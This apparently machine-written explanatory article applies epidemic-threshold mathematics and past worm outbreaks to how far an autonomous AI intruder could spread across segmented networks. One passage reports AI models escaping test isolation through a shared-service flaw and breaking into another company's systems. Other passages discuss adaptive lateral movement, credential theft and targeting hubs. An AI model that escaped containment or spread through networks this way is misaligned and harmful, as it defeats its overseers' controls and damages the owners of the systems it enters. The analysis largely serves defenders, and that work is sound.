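# Network topology as a limit on how far an autonomous agent can spread

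## What does it mean for a network to limit an agent's spread?

A network's topology is the pattern of which machines can connect to which others and which accounts can log in where. An intruder that has taken over one machine usually wants more, and topology limits its spread because it can only move along connections that exist. Researchers have studied this limit for decades, mostly in computer worms. Worm outbreaks also used to stop when they ran out of machines with a flaw the worm could exploit. AI agents that can break into machines by themselves weaken that second limit, which makes topology more important.

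A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. To get into each new machine, it needs an exploit, a working method of using a particular software flaw to gain access. Past worms carried their exploits with them. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a single Windows flaw, so patching that flaw protected a machine from that route of attack. Some worms had several exploits, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever wrote the worm always chose them in advance, so patching a finite list of flaws was enough to interrupt the spread.

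An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or network access, over many steps without a person directing each one. Most agents do ordinary office or programming work. An agent used for break-ins is adaptive if it works out how to get into each target from what it finds there. It might use an unpatched flaw on one machine, a badly configured web server on the next and a reused password on a third. Guan and colleagues built a worm around such an agent and tested it in an isolated network. The worm did not need zero-days, which are flaws unknown to both the software's maker and the defender.

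The reused password is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves an identity to a machine. Credentials are important for lateral movement, which is going from one compromised machine to others inside the same network. According to MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a public catalogue of security terms, intruders may install their own tools for this or use legitimate credentials with the tools already on the system, which can be harder to notice. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) explains that the first victim's machine seldom holds what the intruder is after, so the intruder has to steal and use somebody else's credentials to get at machines the first victim could not use.

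### Having a path and getting in

An intruder can fail to take over a machine for two reasons. It may have no path to the machine, because nothing it controls can send traffic or log in there. Or it may have a path but still not get in, because the machine has no flaw the intruder can use and accepts no credential the intruder holds. In both cases the machine is not compromised, and a defender who examines it afterwards might not be able to tell which reason applied.

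Patching flaws makes machines harder to break into but doesn't remove any of the paths between them. Segmentation removes paths by dividing the network into parts with few permitted connections between them, but it doesn't fix any flaws.

Patching a single weakness can stop a worm but do little to stop an adaptive agent, as an invented example shows. Suppose a machine could have any of ten weaknesses, each present with a probability of one in five, independently of the others. A worm that can exploit only one of them gets in 20% of the time, and patching that weakness everywhere reduces this to zero. An agent that can exploit any of the ten gets in unless all ten are absent, so its chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The same patch lowers its chance only to 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%.

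In practice, weaknesses are correlated. A neglected machine tends to have several, while a well-kept one may have none that matter and so stops an adaptive agent just as it stops a worm. Patching therefore still helps, but a defender now has to fix all the weaknesses on a machine, where fixing one used to be enough.

If an agent could break into any machine it can connect to, the only machines safe from it would be those it had no path to. The network's topology would then set the upper limit on how far the agent could spread. This limit is useful even to defenders who doubt such an agent will exist, because it gives them a worst case that does not depend on guessing how capable next year's models will be.

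Experiments have not yet tested this limit much. The 2026 worm was tested on a flat network, where every machine could reach every other. In their public summary, Guan and colleagues say they expect that even basic segmentation would have cut its reach substantially.

### Six machines

To work out what an intruder could reach, researchers draw the network as a graph. Each machine is a node, and an account or a software agent can be one too. An edge runs from one node to another if an intruder on the first could move to the second. Edges have a direction. For example, a backup server may be able to log in to every laptop in an office while no laptop can log in to the server. A path is a chain of edges followed in their direction, and a node's reachable set is every node that a path from it leads to. In *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a review of how contagion spreads, Pastor-Satorras,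 Castellano and colleagues (2014) note that direction restricts where an infection can travel, and that a path from one node to another does not guarantee a path back.

A network has six machines, A to F, with the edges A→B, B→C, C→B, D→C and D→E. F has no edges. An intruder that starts on A can move only to B, and from B only to C. The only edge out of C leads back to B, so the intruder can go no further. The reachable set of A is B and C.

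That calculation doesn't depend on the intruder's skill. Even an intruder that could break into every machine it could connect to would end up with three of the six, counting the one it started on. D→C lets D act on C, but it doesn't let an intruder move from C to D. Someone who read the map without the arrows would wrongly think D was exposed, because A, B, C, D and E are all connected.

Then an administrator logs in to C to fix something, and the session leaves behind a credential for D. This happens routinely. In Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, John Lambert explains that several common kinds of Windows login let an intruder who controls the machine steal the user's credentials. The intruder on C can now log in to D as the administrator, so the graph has a new edge, C→D.

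| Intruder starts on | Reaches before the login | Reaches after the login |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, C, D, E |
| B | C | C, D, E |
| C | B | B, D, E |
| D | B, C, E | B, C, E |
| E | nothing | nothing |
| F | nothing | nothing |

The login increased the number of ordered pairs of machines in which the first can reach the second from 7 to 13. No machine acquired a new software flaw, so a scan for missing patches would give the same results before and after. D could already reach E, so A, B and C can now reach it too, even though the administrator never logged in to E and the credential was not for it. F is still out of reach.

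The table also shows how much an intruder's reach depends on where it lands. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe large directed networks as having a core, in which every node can reach every other, along with nodes that lead into the core, nodes that the core leads out to, and some that fit none of these groups. The six machines have a similar structure on a small scale. At first, B and C form the core, A and D lead into it, and E can be reached from D but not from the core. The login adds D to the core, which puts E downstream. An intruder that lands in the core, or anywhere that leads into it, can reach the core and everything downstream, but one that lands on E cannot spread.

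How far an intruder can spread also depends on how long it stays. Lambert observes that attackers can sit on a compromised machine and wait until a valuable account logs on. If the administrator visits C once a month and the credential disappears an hour later, a map drawn on a typical day will show D as unreachable from A. That is accurate for an intruder that stays a day, but one that stays unnoticed for a month can use any edge that appears during the month, provided it is in position while the edge exists.

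### Several graphs over the same machines

The six-machine drawing has one kind of arrow, but real machines are linked in several ways, and the graph for one kind of link can look very different from the graph for another.

In *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues compared four networks. The first links any two computers that can communicate over the internet's basic addressing protocol. Inside a corporation, this network is almost completely connected, so on its own it would hardly limit an intruder. The second links two computers if some user has administrator rights on both. The 382 machines they studied at a large company fell into four distinct groups by number of these links. The other two networks link people, the third through address books and the fourth through recent email exchanges. The Nimda worm could spread over the first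 network by attacking web servers and over the second by copying itself from disk to disk.

Login rights can connect machines that their owners don't think of as connected. Lambert's example is an administrator called Bob, who manages a domain controller (the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network) from his own workstation. Anyone else with administrator rights on that workstation can take over Bob's account and then the domain controller. Those people also log in to other machines, and each of those machines is therefore a step on a path to the domain controller.

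Messages between AI agents form another graph. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, describes a procurement agent whose output other agents rely on. Its owners have given it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow inherits all of that access. The paper also gives a simpler case, in which agent A fully trusts agent B, so a compromise of B can affect A. The intruder's path runs from B to A, opposite to the direction of trust, so the arrow is easy to draw backwards.

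An AI intruder also needs access to a language model, which requires a powerful processor that most machines lack. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, copies on weak machines sent their reasoning queries to compromised machines with graphics processors, so the worm depended on one set of links to spread and another to keep working. Suppose the only such processor in the six-machine network is on A, and the intruder reaches E, which has no outgoing edges. A copy on E can't use the model unless the connection the intruder came in by can also relay queries back towards A. A defender might therefore contain an agent by cutting links that a traditional worm would not have needed.

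Where these graphs offer alternative ways to move, an intruder can use all of them, so it can sometimes reach nodes that it could not reach through any one graph. If the only edge in the login graph is A→B and the only edge in the message graph is B→C, neither graph has a path from A to C, but an intruder that can use both has one. Where a move requires several things at once, each requirement shrinks the intruder's reach. For example, an intruder on C cannot use a stolen password for D from there if C cannot open a connection to D.

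### Who decides where the edges are

In practice, software decides nearly all of a network's edges, though the discussion so far has treated them as given. Firewalls pass or drop traffic according to rules, login services check credentials, and other software separates virtual machines on the same physical computer. Any of these programs can have a flaw, and an intruder that finds one may create an edge that isn't on any map of the network. This is the most serious doubt about whether topology can limit capable agents.

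Lambert concedes part of this, writing that a machine with a vulnerability can let attackers suddenly create new edges in the graph. Some edges exist without anyone knowing, as when a person uses the same password in two networks that are supposed to be separate. Balthrop and colleagues point out that the shape of the network depends on how the infection spreads, so a virus writer who meets a defence built for one shape can rewrite the virus to use another. They conclude that controls resting on detailed assumptions about topology are unlikely to be generally effective. An adaptive agent could make the switch in the middle of an attack, without waiting for someone to write a new version.

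AI models have already got past a boundary of this kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models, during security tests in July 2026, got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into another company's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI traces their exit from the test environment to a previously unknown flaw in a shared service.

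The same doubt applies to the six-machine example. Before the administrator's login, something kept C from reaching D. If it was a firewall, the claim that even a perfectly skilled intruder on A reaches only B and C depends on the firewall having no flaws. Otherwise, the intruder could have reached D by breaking the firewall. F is a better candidate for real isolation if it has no network hardware, because then no flaw in the other five machines would help the intruder reach it, unless somebody carried a drive over from one of them.

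The distinction between having no path to a machine and being unable to get into it is blurry, but it can still be useful. With patching, a defender has to keep thousands of laptops and servers secure at all times. Segmentation requires the same care for far fewer firewalls and login services, some of which are simple enough to check thoroughly. However, each of these components protects everything behind it, so one unknown flaw can open many edges at once.

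If an intruder can make its own edges, the reachable set on the map is therefore the least it might reach. That set is an upper limit only to the extent that the software enforcing the map stops the intruder from adding edges. Estimating this requires evidence of how often intruders have made new edges, how much skill they needed, and where those edges led.

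## When does spread on a network die out, and what changes when the intruder adapts?

A reachable set lists everything an intruder could get to. Most intruders take less than that because some of their attempts fail, and one that fails often enough stops spreading long before it has taken the whole set. Epidemiologists worked out when this happens, first for diseases and later for computer viruses. It depends on the shape of the network and on how often attempts succeed. The usual calculations hold both fixed for the whole outbreak, but an adaptive agent can improve its success rate as it spreads.

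The simplest calculation uses the reproduction number, R, the average number of other machines that one compromised machine compromises. If R is 0.5, ten compromised machines lead to about five more, those five lead to two or three more, and the outbreak stops at around twenty. In general, when R is below 1, an outbreak that starts from one machine reaches 1/(1 − R) machines on average, including the first. If R is above 1, each round tends to be larger than the last, and an outbreak that survives its first few rounds keeps growing until it runs short of machines to compromise.

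Researchers calculate R for AI agents that infect each other through messages. *AgentWorm* (2026) multiplies an assumed five contacts per agent by a measured success rate, which gives an R of 2.0 for the most resistant model and 4.2 for a compliant one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) instead counts who infected whom in simulations and finds values of 1.3 to 2.1, with a few agents causing most of the infections. Assuming that every agent has five contacts hides this unevenness. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié point out in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that R could be different for every node on a general network, so it isn't clear which value to use.

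### Outbreaks as percolation

Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* accounts for network structure, starting with the transmissibility, T, which is the probability that an intruder on one node ever crosses a given edge. If the intruder crosses at an average rate r and stays on the first machine for a time τ, then T = 1 − e^(−rτ). Suppose an intruder needs ten days on average to cross an edge. If defenders clean each machine two days after the intruder gets in, T is 18%. If they take a month, T is 95%.

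We can decide before the outbreak starts which edges the intruder would cross, by keeping each edge with probability T and erasing the others. The outbreak then consists of exactly the machines that the remaining edges connect to the starting machine. Physicists call this percolation, and they already knew a lot about when the remaining edges form one big cluster rather than many small ones.

The condition for a big cluster takes a few steps to derive. Call the number of edges at a machine its degree, k. An intruder that follows an edge tends to arrive at a well-connected machine, because a machine with ten edges sits at the end of ten times as many edges as a machine with one. After correcting for this, the average degree of the machine it arrives at is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. The intruder came in by one of those edges, which leaves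 ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1 to go out by, and it gets across a fraction T of them. Large outbreaks become possible when the product exceeds 1, which happens when T is above

T = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

This value is the epidemic threshold. Newman checked the theory against simulated outbreaks on networks of 100,000 nodes. In one case the formula gave a threshold of 0.329, and the simulations gave about 0.32. A model with the same average number of transmissions but no network gave 0.558, so anyone relying on it would have thought a T of 0.4 was safe.

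Newman assumes that the network is very large and random apart from its degrees, so it has almost no short loops. Office networks have many, since machines in one department tend to connect to each other. Loops waste some of an intruder's effort because they lead it back to machines it already holds. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how spread changes with T than for predicting an outbreak in a particular company.

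### What retrying does

In a large network with an average of four random links per machine, ⟨k²⟩ is 20, so the threshold is 4/(20 − 4), or 0.25.

Suppose a worm tries each edge once and succeeds 20% of the time. The first machine has four neighbours on average, so it infects an average of 0.8 more. Each of those has four further neighbours on average, so the next round adds 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … comes to 5, so the average outbreak is five machines, whether the network has ten thousand or ten million.

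An intruder that makes three independent tries at each edge fails only if all three fail, so the probability T of crossing an edge rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488, well above the threshold. Let S be the share of the network that a large outbreak reaches. Each of a machine's edges brings in the intruder with probability T × S, because the neighbour must be compromised and the crossing must succeed. With four random edges on average, a machine escapes infection with probability e^(−4TS), so S = 1 − e^(−4TS), an equation Draief and colleagues also use. For T = 0.488, S is about 78%.

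| Independent tries per edge | Transmissibility | Size of outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5 machines on average |
| 2 | 0.36 | 54% of the network, if it becomes large |
| 3 | 0.49 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 97% |
| Succeeds on every edge | 1 | 98% |

With no other change, a second try is enough to turn an outbreak of five machines into one that takes over half the network. An outbreak can still die out early if the first few attempts go badly. In this model, the chance that an outbreak becomes large equals the share of the network that a large outbreak takes, so an intruder with three tries fails to spread widely 22% of the time.

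Further down the table, extra tries add less and less. At T = 1 the intruder crosses every edge, so the erasing step removes nothing and the outbreak is every machine reachable from the starting one. The 2% that escape are nearly all machines with no links. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, show that this also holds when edges have directions, because an outbreak is always the set of nodes reachable from the start along surviving edges.

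In the example, a defender facing such an intruder can change only the average number of links per machine, which is four. Halving it to two still leaves about 80% of the network in one cluster. To keep outbreaks small when every attempt succeeds, the average has to fall below one, and by then the network has already split into disconnected pieces.

### Networks with very uneven degrees

Because Newman's formula squares the degrees, a few well-connected machines can greatly lower the threshold. Suppose 1% of machines have 202 links each and the rest have two. The average is still four, but ⟨k²⟩ rises from 20 to 412, and the threshold falls from 0.25 to just under 0.01. The worm that previously stopped after five machines has a 20% success rate, which is now about twenty times the threshold.

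In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed that the threshold can fall to zero. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k falls off as a power of k, slowly enough that some nodes have enormous numbers of links. When the power is between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without bound as the network grows, so the threshold goes to zero and even a very weak infection can persist. They proposed this to explain why many viruses in records from 1996 to 2000 had survived for months at a low level, when the standard theory implied they should either spread widely or disappear.

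The result is less alarming than it sounds. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani assume that a cured machine can be reinfected immediately, which fits a machine that has been wiped but not patched. They also found that a weak infection persists only at a very low level. The infected share in their model is roughly 2e^(−1/(mλ)), where λ is the infection rate divided by the cure rate and m is half the average degree. With m = 3, a λ of 0.05 infects about 0.25% of machines, while a λ of 0.1 infects about 7%. Real networks are also finite, and *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with pointing out that a finite scale-free network has a positive threshold. A company network of a few thousand machines therefore has one too, though it may be very low.

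In those figures, doubling the infection rate multiplied the infected share by 28, with no change to the network. An intruder that learns to get in twice as fast could therefore go from a minor problem to a serious one without crossing a threshold.

### The threshold from the whole map

Newman's formula uses only the degrees, so two networks with the same degrees get the same threshold even if a firewall divides one of them. Another approach uses every edge by representing the network as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for each machine, with a 1 where an edge exists and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by itself counts the two-step routes between machines, multiplying by it again counts three-step routes, and so on. Once routes are long enough, each extra step multiplies their number by about the same factor, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ₁.

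An intruder that crosses each edge with probability β completes a route of t steps with probability β^t. There are roughly λ₁^t such routes, so the expected number of break-ins t steps from the start is at most about (βλ₁)^t. This number shrinks towards zero if β is below the threshold 1/λ₁. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that λ₁ can't exceed the largest degree in the network, so a network without hubs can't have a very low threshold. On a flat network of 1,000 machines, λ₁ is 999, so a worm reaches the threshold if about one in a thousand of its attempts succeeds.

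Wang and three co-workers proposed this threshold in 2003, and *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, gives a fuller account. In their model, infection crosses every link at the same rate β, and every infected machine recovers at the same rate δ and can then catch the infection again. The infection dies out if β/δ is below 1/λ₁. They derive this by assuming that a machine's neighbours are infected independently of one another, which isn't quite true because neighbours infect each other.

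Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, proved the result without that assumption. Below the threshold, the expected time until the infection disappears grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. An infection above the threshold may also die out quickly, so they give a separate condition for a long-lasting outbreak, based on bottlenecks. For every group of machines up to a certain size, they divide the number of links leaving the group by the number of machines in it. If the lowest of these ratios times the infection rate exceeds the cure rate, the expected lifetime of the outbreak is extremely long in a large network.

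Draief and colleagues model machines that can't be infected twice, because they have been patched or are off the network. If βλ₁ is below 1, an outbreak that starts on one machine infects at most √n/(1 − βλ₁) of the n machines on average. Outbreaks below this threshold can still be large. For example, if a central server is linked to 10,000 machines that have no other links, λ₁ is 100, so a β of 0.005 is half the threshold. An intruder that starts on the server still infects about 50 of the other machines, while one that starts on an ordinary machine usually infects no others.

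By contrast, their other example is a large ring, where each machine links to one on either side and λ₁ is 2. An intruder with a 90% success rate is far above the threshold of 0.5, yet it takes over only 19 machines on average, because it can spread in just two directions and a single failure in either one stops it in that direction.

The eigenvalue is also a poor guide when edges have directions and the intruder rarely fails. The administrator's login in the six-machine network raised λ₁ from 1 to √2, which lowered the threshold from 1 to about 0.71. The edges A→B and D→E have no effect on either figure, because no route can use them more than once. A one-way chain of a thousand machines has no loops, so its λ₁ is zero and no success rate is above the threshold. But an intruder that never fails and lands at the head of the chain takes over all thousand. A defender who expects T to be near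 1 should calculate reachable sets instead of relying on the threshold.

For intruders with a fixed success rate, *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) shows that the network affects the threshold only through the eigenvalue λ₁ in a wide range of spreading models. *Statistical Network Analysis* (2023) notes that this puts the pathogen on one side of the inequality and the network on the other. Defenders can therefore measure the network's side without knowing which worm will arrive. With an adaptive agent, the intruder's side can change during the outbreak, partly because of what the agent learns about the network.

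### How few links must segments have?

Segmentation changes the calculation because an intruder may move easily within a segment and only rarely between segments. Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba (1997), in *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing*, studied this for diseases in households and schools. Translated to machines, their formula is

R* = μ × R_G,

where R_G is the average number of machines outside its own segment that one compromised machine goes on to compromise, and μ is the average number of machines that fall within a segment after the intruder lands there. R* is then the average number of new segments that each fallen segment leads to, and a large outbreak is possible when it exceeds 1.

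Suppose each segment has 50 machines and an intruder that enters a segment always takes over all of them. Then μ is 50, and R* stays below 1 only if R_G is below 0.02. This means that each machine must have, on average, fewer than 0.02 links out of the segment that the intruder would succeed in crossing, or fewer than one for the whole segment.

Retrying can break this limit as well. If the firewall around each segment permits ten outward connections and an intruder has a 5% chance of getting across each, there is an average of half a usable link per segment, and the average outbreak stops after two segments, or 100 machines. With three independent tries, the chance per connection rises to 14%. The average is then 1.4 usable links per segment, and most of the network may be at risk. If the intruder always succeeds, all ten connections are usable, and the defender would have to remove more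 than nine per segment, on average, to contain the spread.

Ball and colleagues also show that the effect of protection depends heavily on how it is distributed. They imagine groups of 1,000, in which each infected person infects about three others inside the group and one outside. Nearly everyone in an infected group then catches the disease, so μ and R* are both about 900. Vaccinating everyone in 80% of the groups lowers R* to 180, still far above 1. Vaccinating 80% of the people in every group lowers it to 0.5, because outbreaks within a group then fade after two or three cases and few people carry the infection to other groups. But if just 1% of the groups reach only 50% coverage, large outbreaks become possible again.

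Patching a network evenly works the same way, and it is fragile against a persistent intruder. If the intruder gets three tries at each contact in the well-vaccinated population, and the protected 80% stay immune, the reproduction number within a group rises from 0.6 to about 1.8. Outbreaks there no longer fade, and μ goes from 2.5 to about 107. The chance of getting out of the group also triples, and R* rises from 0.5 to about 64.

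The 1997 model assumes that an infection leaving its group is equally likely to land on anyone, but in office networks many segments connect to the same login and update servers. Ball, Sirl and Trapman (2008), in *Threshold behaviour and final outcome of an epidemic on a random network*, replace the random landings with a fixed network of outside contacts, which is closer to how office networks work. A single server that can reach every segment, and be reached from every segment, would still break the one-link rule. Finding out how often networks contain such servers requires measured login graphs. Guarding these servers is like vaccinating the people with the most contacts.

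Network structure may limit a capable intruder less than a weak one. The survey *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) notes that social structure generally matters more for diseases that are not highly infectious. The retry table supports this, since at high T almost every node is compromised and the detailed pattern of links hardly matters. A segment boundary that makes crossing difficult but leaves a path open may therefore be much less useful against an agent than it was against a worm.

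### When successes are no longer independent

The analysis so far assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and whether this helps the defender depends on why they do.

One cause is the machine the intruder is attacking from. If the intruder finds an administrator's credential there, it may get into every neighbour, and if it finds nothing, it may get into none. Kenah and Robins showed that when one node's successes are correlated, Newman's method can give the wrong chance of a large outbreak, though it still gives the right threshold, average size of small outbreaks and share of the network that a large one takes. In the four-link network with T at 0.488, suppose 48.8% of machines let the intruder into all their neighbours and the rest let it into none. A large outbreak still takes 78% of the network, but the chance of one starting from a random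 machine falls from 78% to about 38%. Miller's *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population* shows that for a given average T, large outbreaks are least likely when infectivity is all or nothing, as it is here.

Targets vary too, and retrying doesn't help against a machine with no weakness the agent can use. Suppose half the machines resist everything the agent can do, and each try against the other half has a 40% chance of success. The success rate on a first try is still 20%, but three tries now raise T only to 0.39, and a large outbreak reaches about 31% of the network, compared with 78% when tries are independent. Even with unlimited tries, it would reach only about 40%. The retry table is therefore closer to a worst case, and how close depends on how many machines the agent can't compromise at all.

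The same machine can be both easy to break into and a good base for spreading further, as with a neglected server that many administrators use. *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models* (2026) proves that, in a population where anyone can infect anyone, both the size of an outbreak and the chance of a large one are greatest when the most susceptible individuals are also the most infectious. A defender who knows how each trait is distributed across machines, but not how the two are paired, can use this case as an upper bound.

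Copies of an agent that share what they learn cause more trouble for the theory, because Ball and colleagues assume that the contacts of different individuals are independent. If one copy works out how to get past the company's standard laptop configuration, every copy can use the method, and T changes across the whole network at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some copy finds such a method early, which would raise T to 0.8, and that otherwise T is 0.05. The average is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.25. Yet there is about a 19% chance of an outbreak that takes 95% of the network, and in the remaining cases the agent barely spreads. A company that estimated T by averaging the results of many break-in tests would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

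An agent can also learn during an outbreak that would otherwise die out. At T = 0.2, an outbreak of five machines involves about twenty attempts at new ones. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of teaching the agent a better method, the agent would have a 64% chance of finding one before it ran out of neighbours. It could then retry the machines that had resisted it, whereas the standard models never retry a failed edge. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could already pick up some new methods while running. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it used security advisories to exploit three flaws that were made public after its language model's training data ended.

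Choosing targets helps an agent most on networks with hubs. In the earlier example, where 1% of machines have 202 links each, about half of all links lead to one of those machines. The agent can concentrate its effort on these hubs, because a 1% success rate against them is enough to cross the threshold even if the agent rarely gets into other machines.

Limited capacity makes it harder for the agent to spread. Newman looked at a case where T is inversely proportional to the infected node's number of links, as it would be if each node had a fixed total effort to divide among them. Large outbreaks then can't happen on any network, because each compromised machine compromises fewer than one other on average. An agent that needs scarce processors to run its model has a limit of this kind, since a copy on a server with 200 links can't work on them all at once. If nobody removes the copy, though,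 it can work through them one after another.

Limiting the time an agent has on each machine is therefore one of the few ways to keep T below 1. In the four-link network, an intruder that needs ten days on average to cross an edge stays below the threshold if defenders remove it from every machine within 2.9 days. If it learns to work twice as fast, they must remove it within 1.4 days.

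## How far did past computer worms spread, and what stopped them?

A worm's author partly chooses the network it spreads over by deciding how it looks for targets. A worm that picks internet addresses at random can try to reach almost any machine, while one that follows address books or saved logins has far fewer links to use. This choice mattered in past outbreaks, but something other than the network often ended the spread.

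### Worms that could try any address

Code Red, which spread in July 2001, generated internet addresses at random and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. There were about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and roughly one in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. Any copy of the worm could try any address, so the number of vulnerable machines limited its spread much more than topology did.

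In *Code-Red* (2002), Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked the Code Red worm by recording its attempts to contact a large block of unused addresses. They counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with new infections peaking at over 2,000 a minute. A version released a week earlier had barely spread, although it used the same exploit. Every copy of that version generated the same list of addresses, so new copies kept trying machines that earlier copies had already tried to infect. The later version differed only in that each copy generated its own list.

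The outbreak was already slowing for lack of targets when it stopped at midnight on a date the worm's author had set. It resumed on 1 August and infected about 275,000 machines that day, probably fewer than before because some owners had patched. Microsoft had released the patch 16 days before the first version of the worm appeared, but many owners waited to install it. In repeated surveys of the machines infected in July, the share with the patch rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned.

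The worm also got into a few private networks that had looked separate from the internet. Moore and his co-authors found 390 infected machines with addresses reserved for internal use. The worm probably reached them through machines connected to both the internet and a private network.

Slammer, in January 2003, also chose addresses at random but spread much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same group, reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months.

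Network operators began filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour. Filtering was very easy because the traffic was recognisable and used a channel that few important services needed, but it did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Limited network capacity slowed the worm after about three minutes, when its copies were sending so much traffic that they competed with each other. This affected the worm's speed much more than its final reach.

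The growth rate of a worm that scans at random is the number of addresses each copy tries per second multiplied by the share of addresses that are vulnerable. An adaptive agent that could get into ten times as many machines as Code Red would therefore grow ten times as fast if it made attempts at the same rate. It would probably make far fewer attempts, though, because it has to investigate each target.

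### Worms that followed contacts and logins

The Morris worm of 1988 collected information about users and networks from the machines it ran on and used this to break into others (Spafford, 1989, *The Internet Worm*). It exploited flaws in one family of Unix systems, guessed passwords, and took advantage of machines that accepted logins from each other without a password. Its author had chosen all of these methods in advance.

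Estimates of the worm's reach range from 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5% to 10% of those on the internet. These totals don't separate machines the worm had no path to from machines it could contact but not break into, so they are weak evidence of how much topology limited it. The worm also infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed down or crashed, which alerted people to it. By the next morning, staff at many sites had captured copies and begun analyzing them.

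We have better evidence about the network that email viruses spread through. These viruses send themselves to the addresses they find on a victim's computer and, unlike worms, usually need someone to open an attachment. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, reconstructed the address-book network of 16,881 active users at a university. They assumed that every recipient opened every attachment and that no machine was protected, so T was 1 and an outbreak infected every computer reachable from its starting point.

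Even this perfect virus reached only about 9,100 people, or 54% of the network. Three-quarters of the users had no address book, so an infection that reached them went no further. Almost nine in ten of the users who escaped had no links at all, meaning they neither kept an address book nor appeared in anyone else's.

The real share at risk was probably higher. *Email Worm Modeling and Defense* objects that Newman and his co-authors left out mailing lists, which can add many links. It also objects that most email worms collect every address stored on a computer, not just those in the address book. The calculation also excluded people outside the university, so it missed any route that left the network and came back in.

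A network with few links can help an intruder if each link leads to a good target. SSH, a program for logging in to other machines, used to keep a readable list of every machine a user had connected to. In 2004, one attacker used these lists to help break into universities, companies, national laboratories and military sites. At one site, the logs recorded connections to the listed machines immediately after the attacker read its list.

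For *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting* (2006), Schechter, Jung and colleagues collected the lists of SSH destinations belonging to 2,477 users on 173 machines and found 12,035 different destinations. They calculated that an intruder with an exploit for the SSH software on every machine could follow the lists from a typical starting point to more than 100 machines in two steps and about 2,000 in three. The count then levelled off, mainly because the researchers had no lists from most of the machines reached, so the true figure could be much higher.

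The links were very unevenly distributed. 5% of users had connections to more than three-quarters of the destinations. Four machines each had over 100 users and over 1,000 destinations, which suggests that people logged in to them to reach other machines. An intruder that controlled one of these gateways could use the credentials of people passing through.

An intruder without such an exploit needs credentials that the listed machines accept. Of the 447 key files in the study, 62% were unencrypted, so anyone who could read the file could use the key. More than a third of the destinations were on lists belonging to users with an unencrypted key. The keys may not have worked on those machines, but an intruder would have had a short list of places to try them.

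Without the lists, an intruder would have had to search for machines running SSH. Schechter and colleagues estimate that one list entry could replace between 10 and 2,000 scanning attempts, depending on how much the intruder already knew about the network. Scanning is also easier to detect because most attempts fail. Schechter and colleagues proposed scrambling the names on the list so that SSH could still recognise a machine but an intruder couldn't tell where it was. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used version of the program, adopted the idea.

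Scrambling removed an easy map of the network but left every link in place. It should work best against a program that searches only one place. An adaptive agent could find the same information in command histories, configuration files and logs, so hiding the network's structure is probably a weaker defence against such an agent than removing links.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry (May 2017) and NotPetya (June 2017) damaged data on the machines they infected. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

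WannaCry stopped spreading after seven hours because of an accidental kill switch. Each copy shut down if it could reach a certain web address, which a security researcher registered while studying the worm. This protected only machines that could contact the address, so a copy already inside a network cut off from the internet would keep running.

NotPetya is the closest precedent for an intruder with more than one way in. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by many companies operating in Ukraine. Company firewalls let the update through because it came from a trusted supplier. A single update server gave the attackers a path into many otherwise separate networks.

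Inside each network, NotPetya used the leaked exploits against unpatched Windows machines. It also collected credentials from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. This let it infect even a fully patched machine if that machine accepted one of those credentials.

NotPetya searched for victims on the networks it was already in and those connected to them, whereas WannaCry scanned the whole internet. Halstead and Righetti say that NotPetya's designers meant to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm around the world. It crossed borders partly through the internal networks that linked multinational companies' Ukrainian offices to their offices elsewhere. Those networks had a boundary with the internet but often few barriers between countries.

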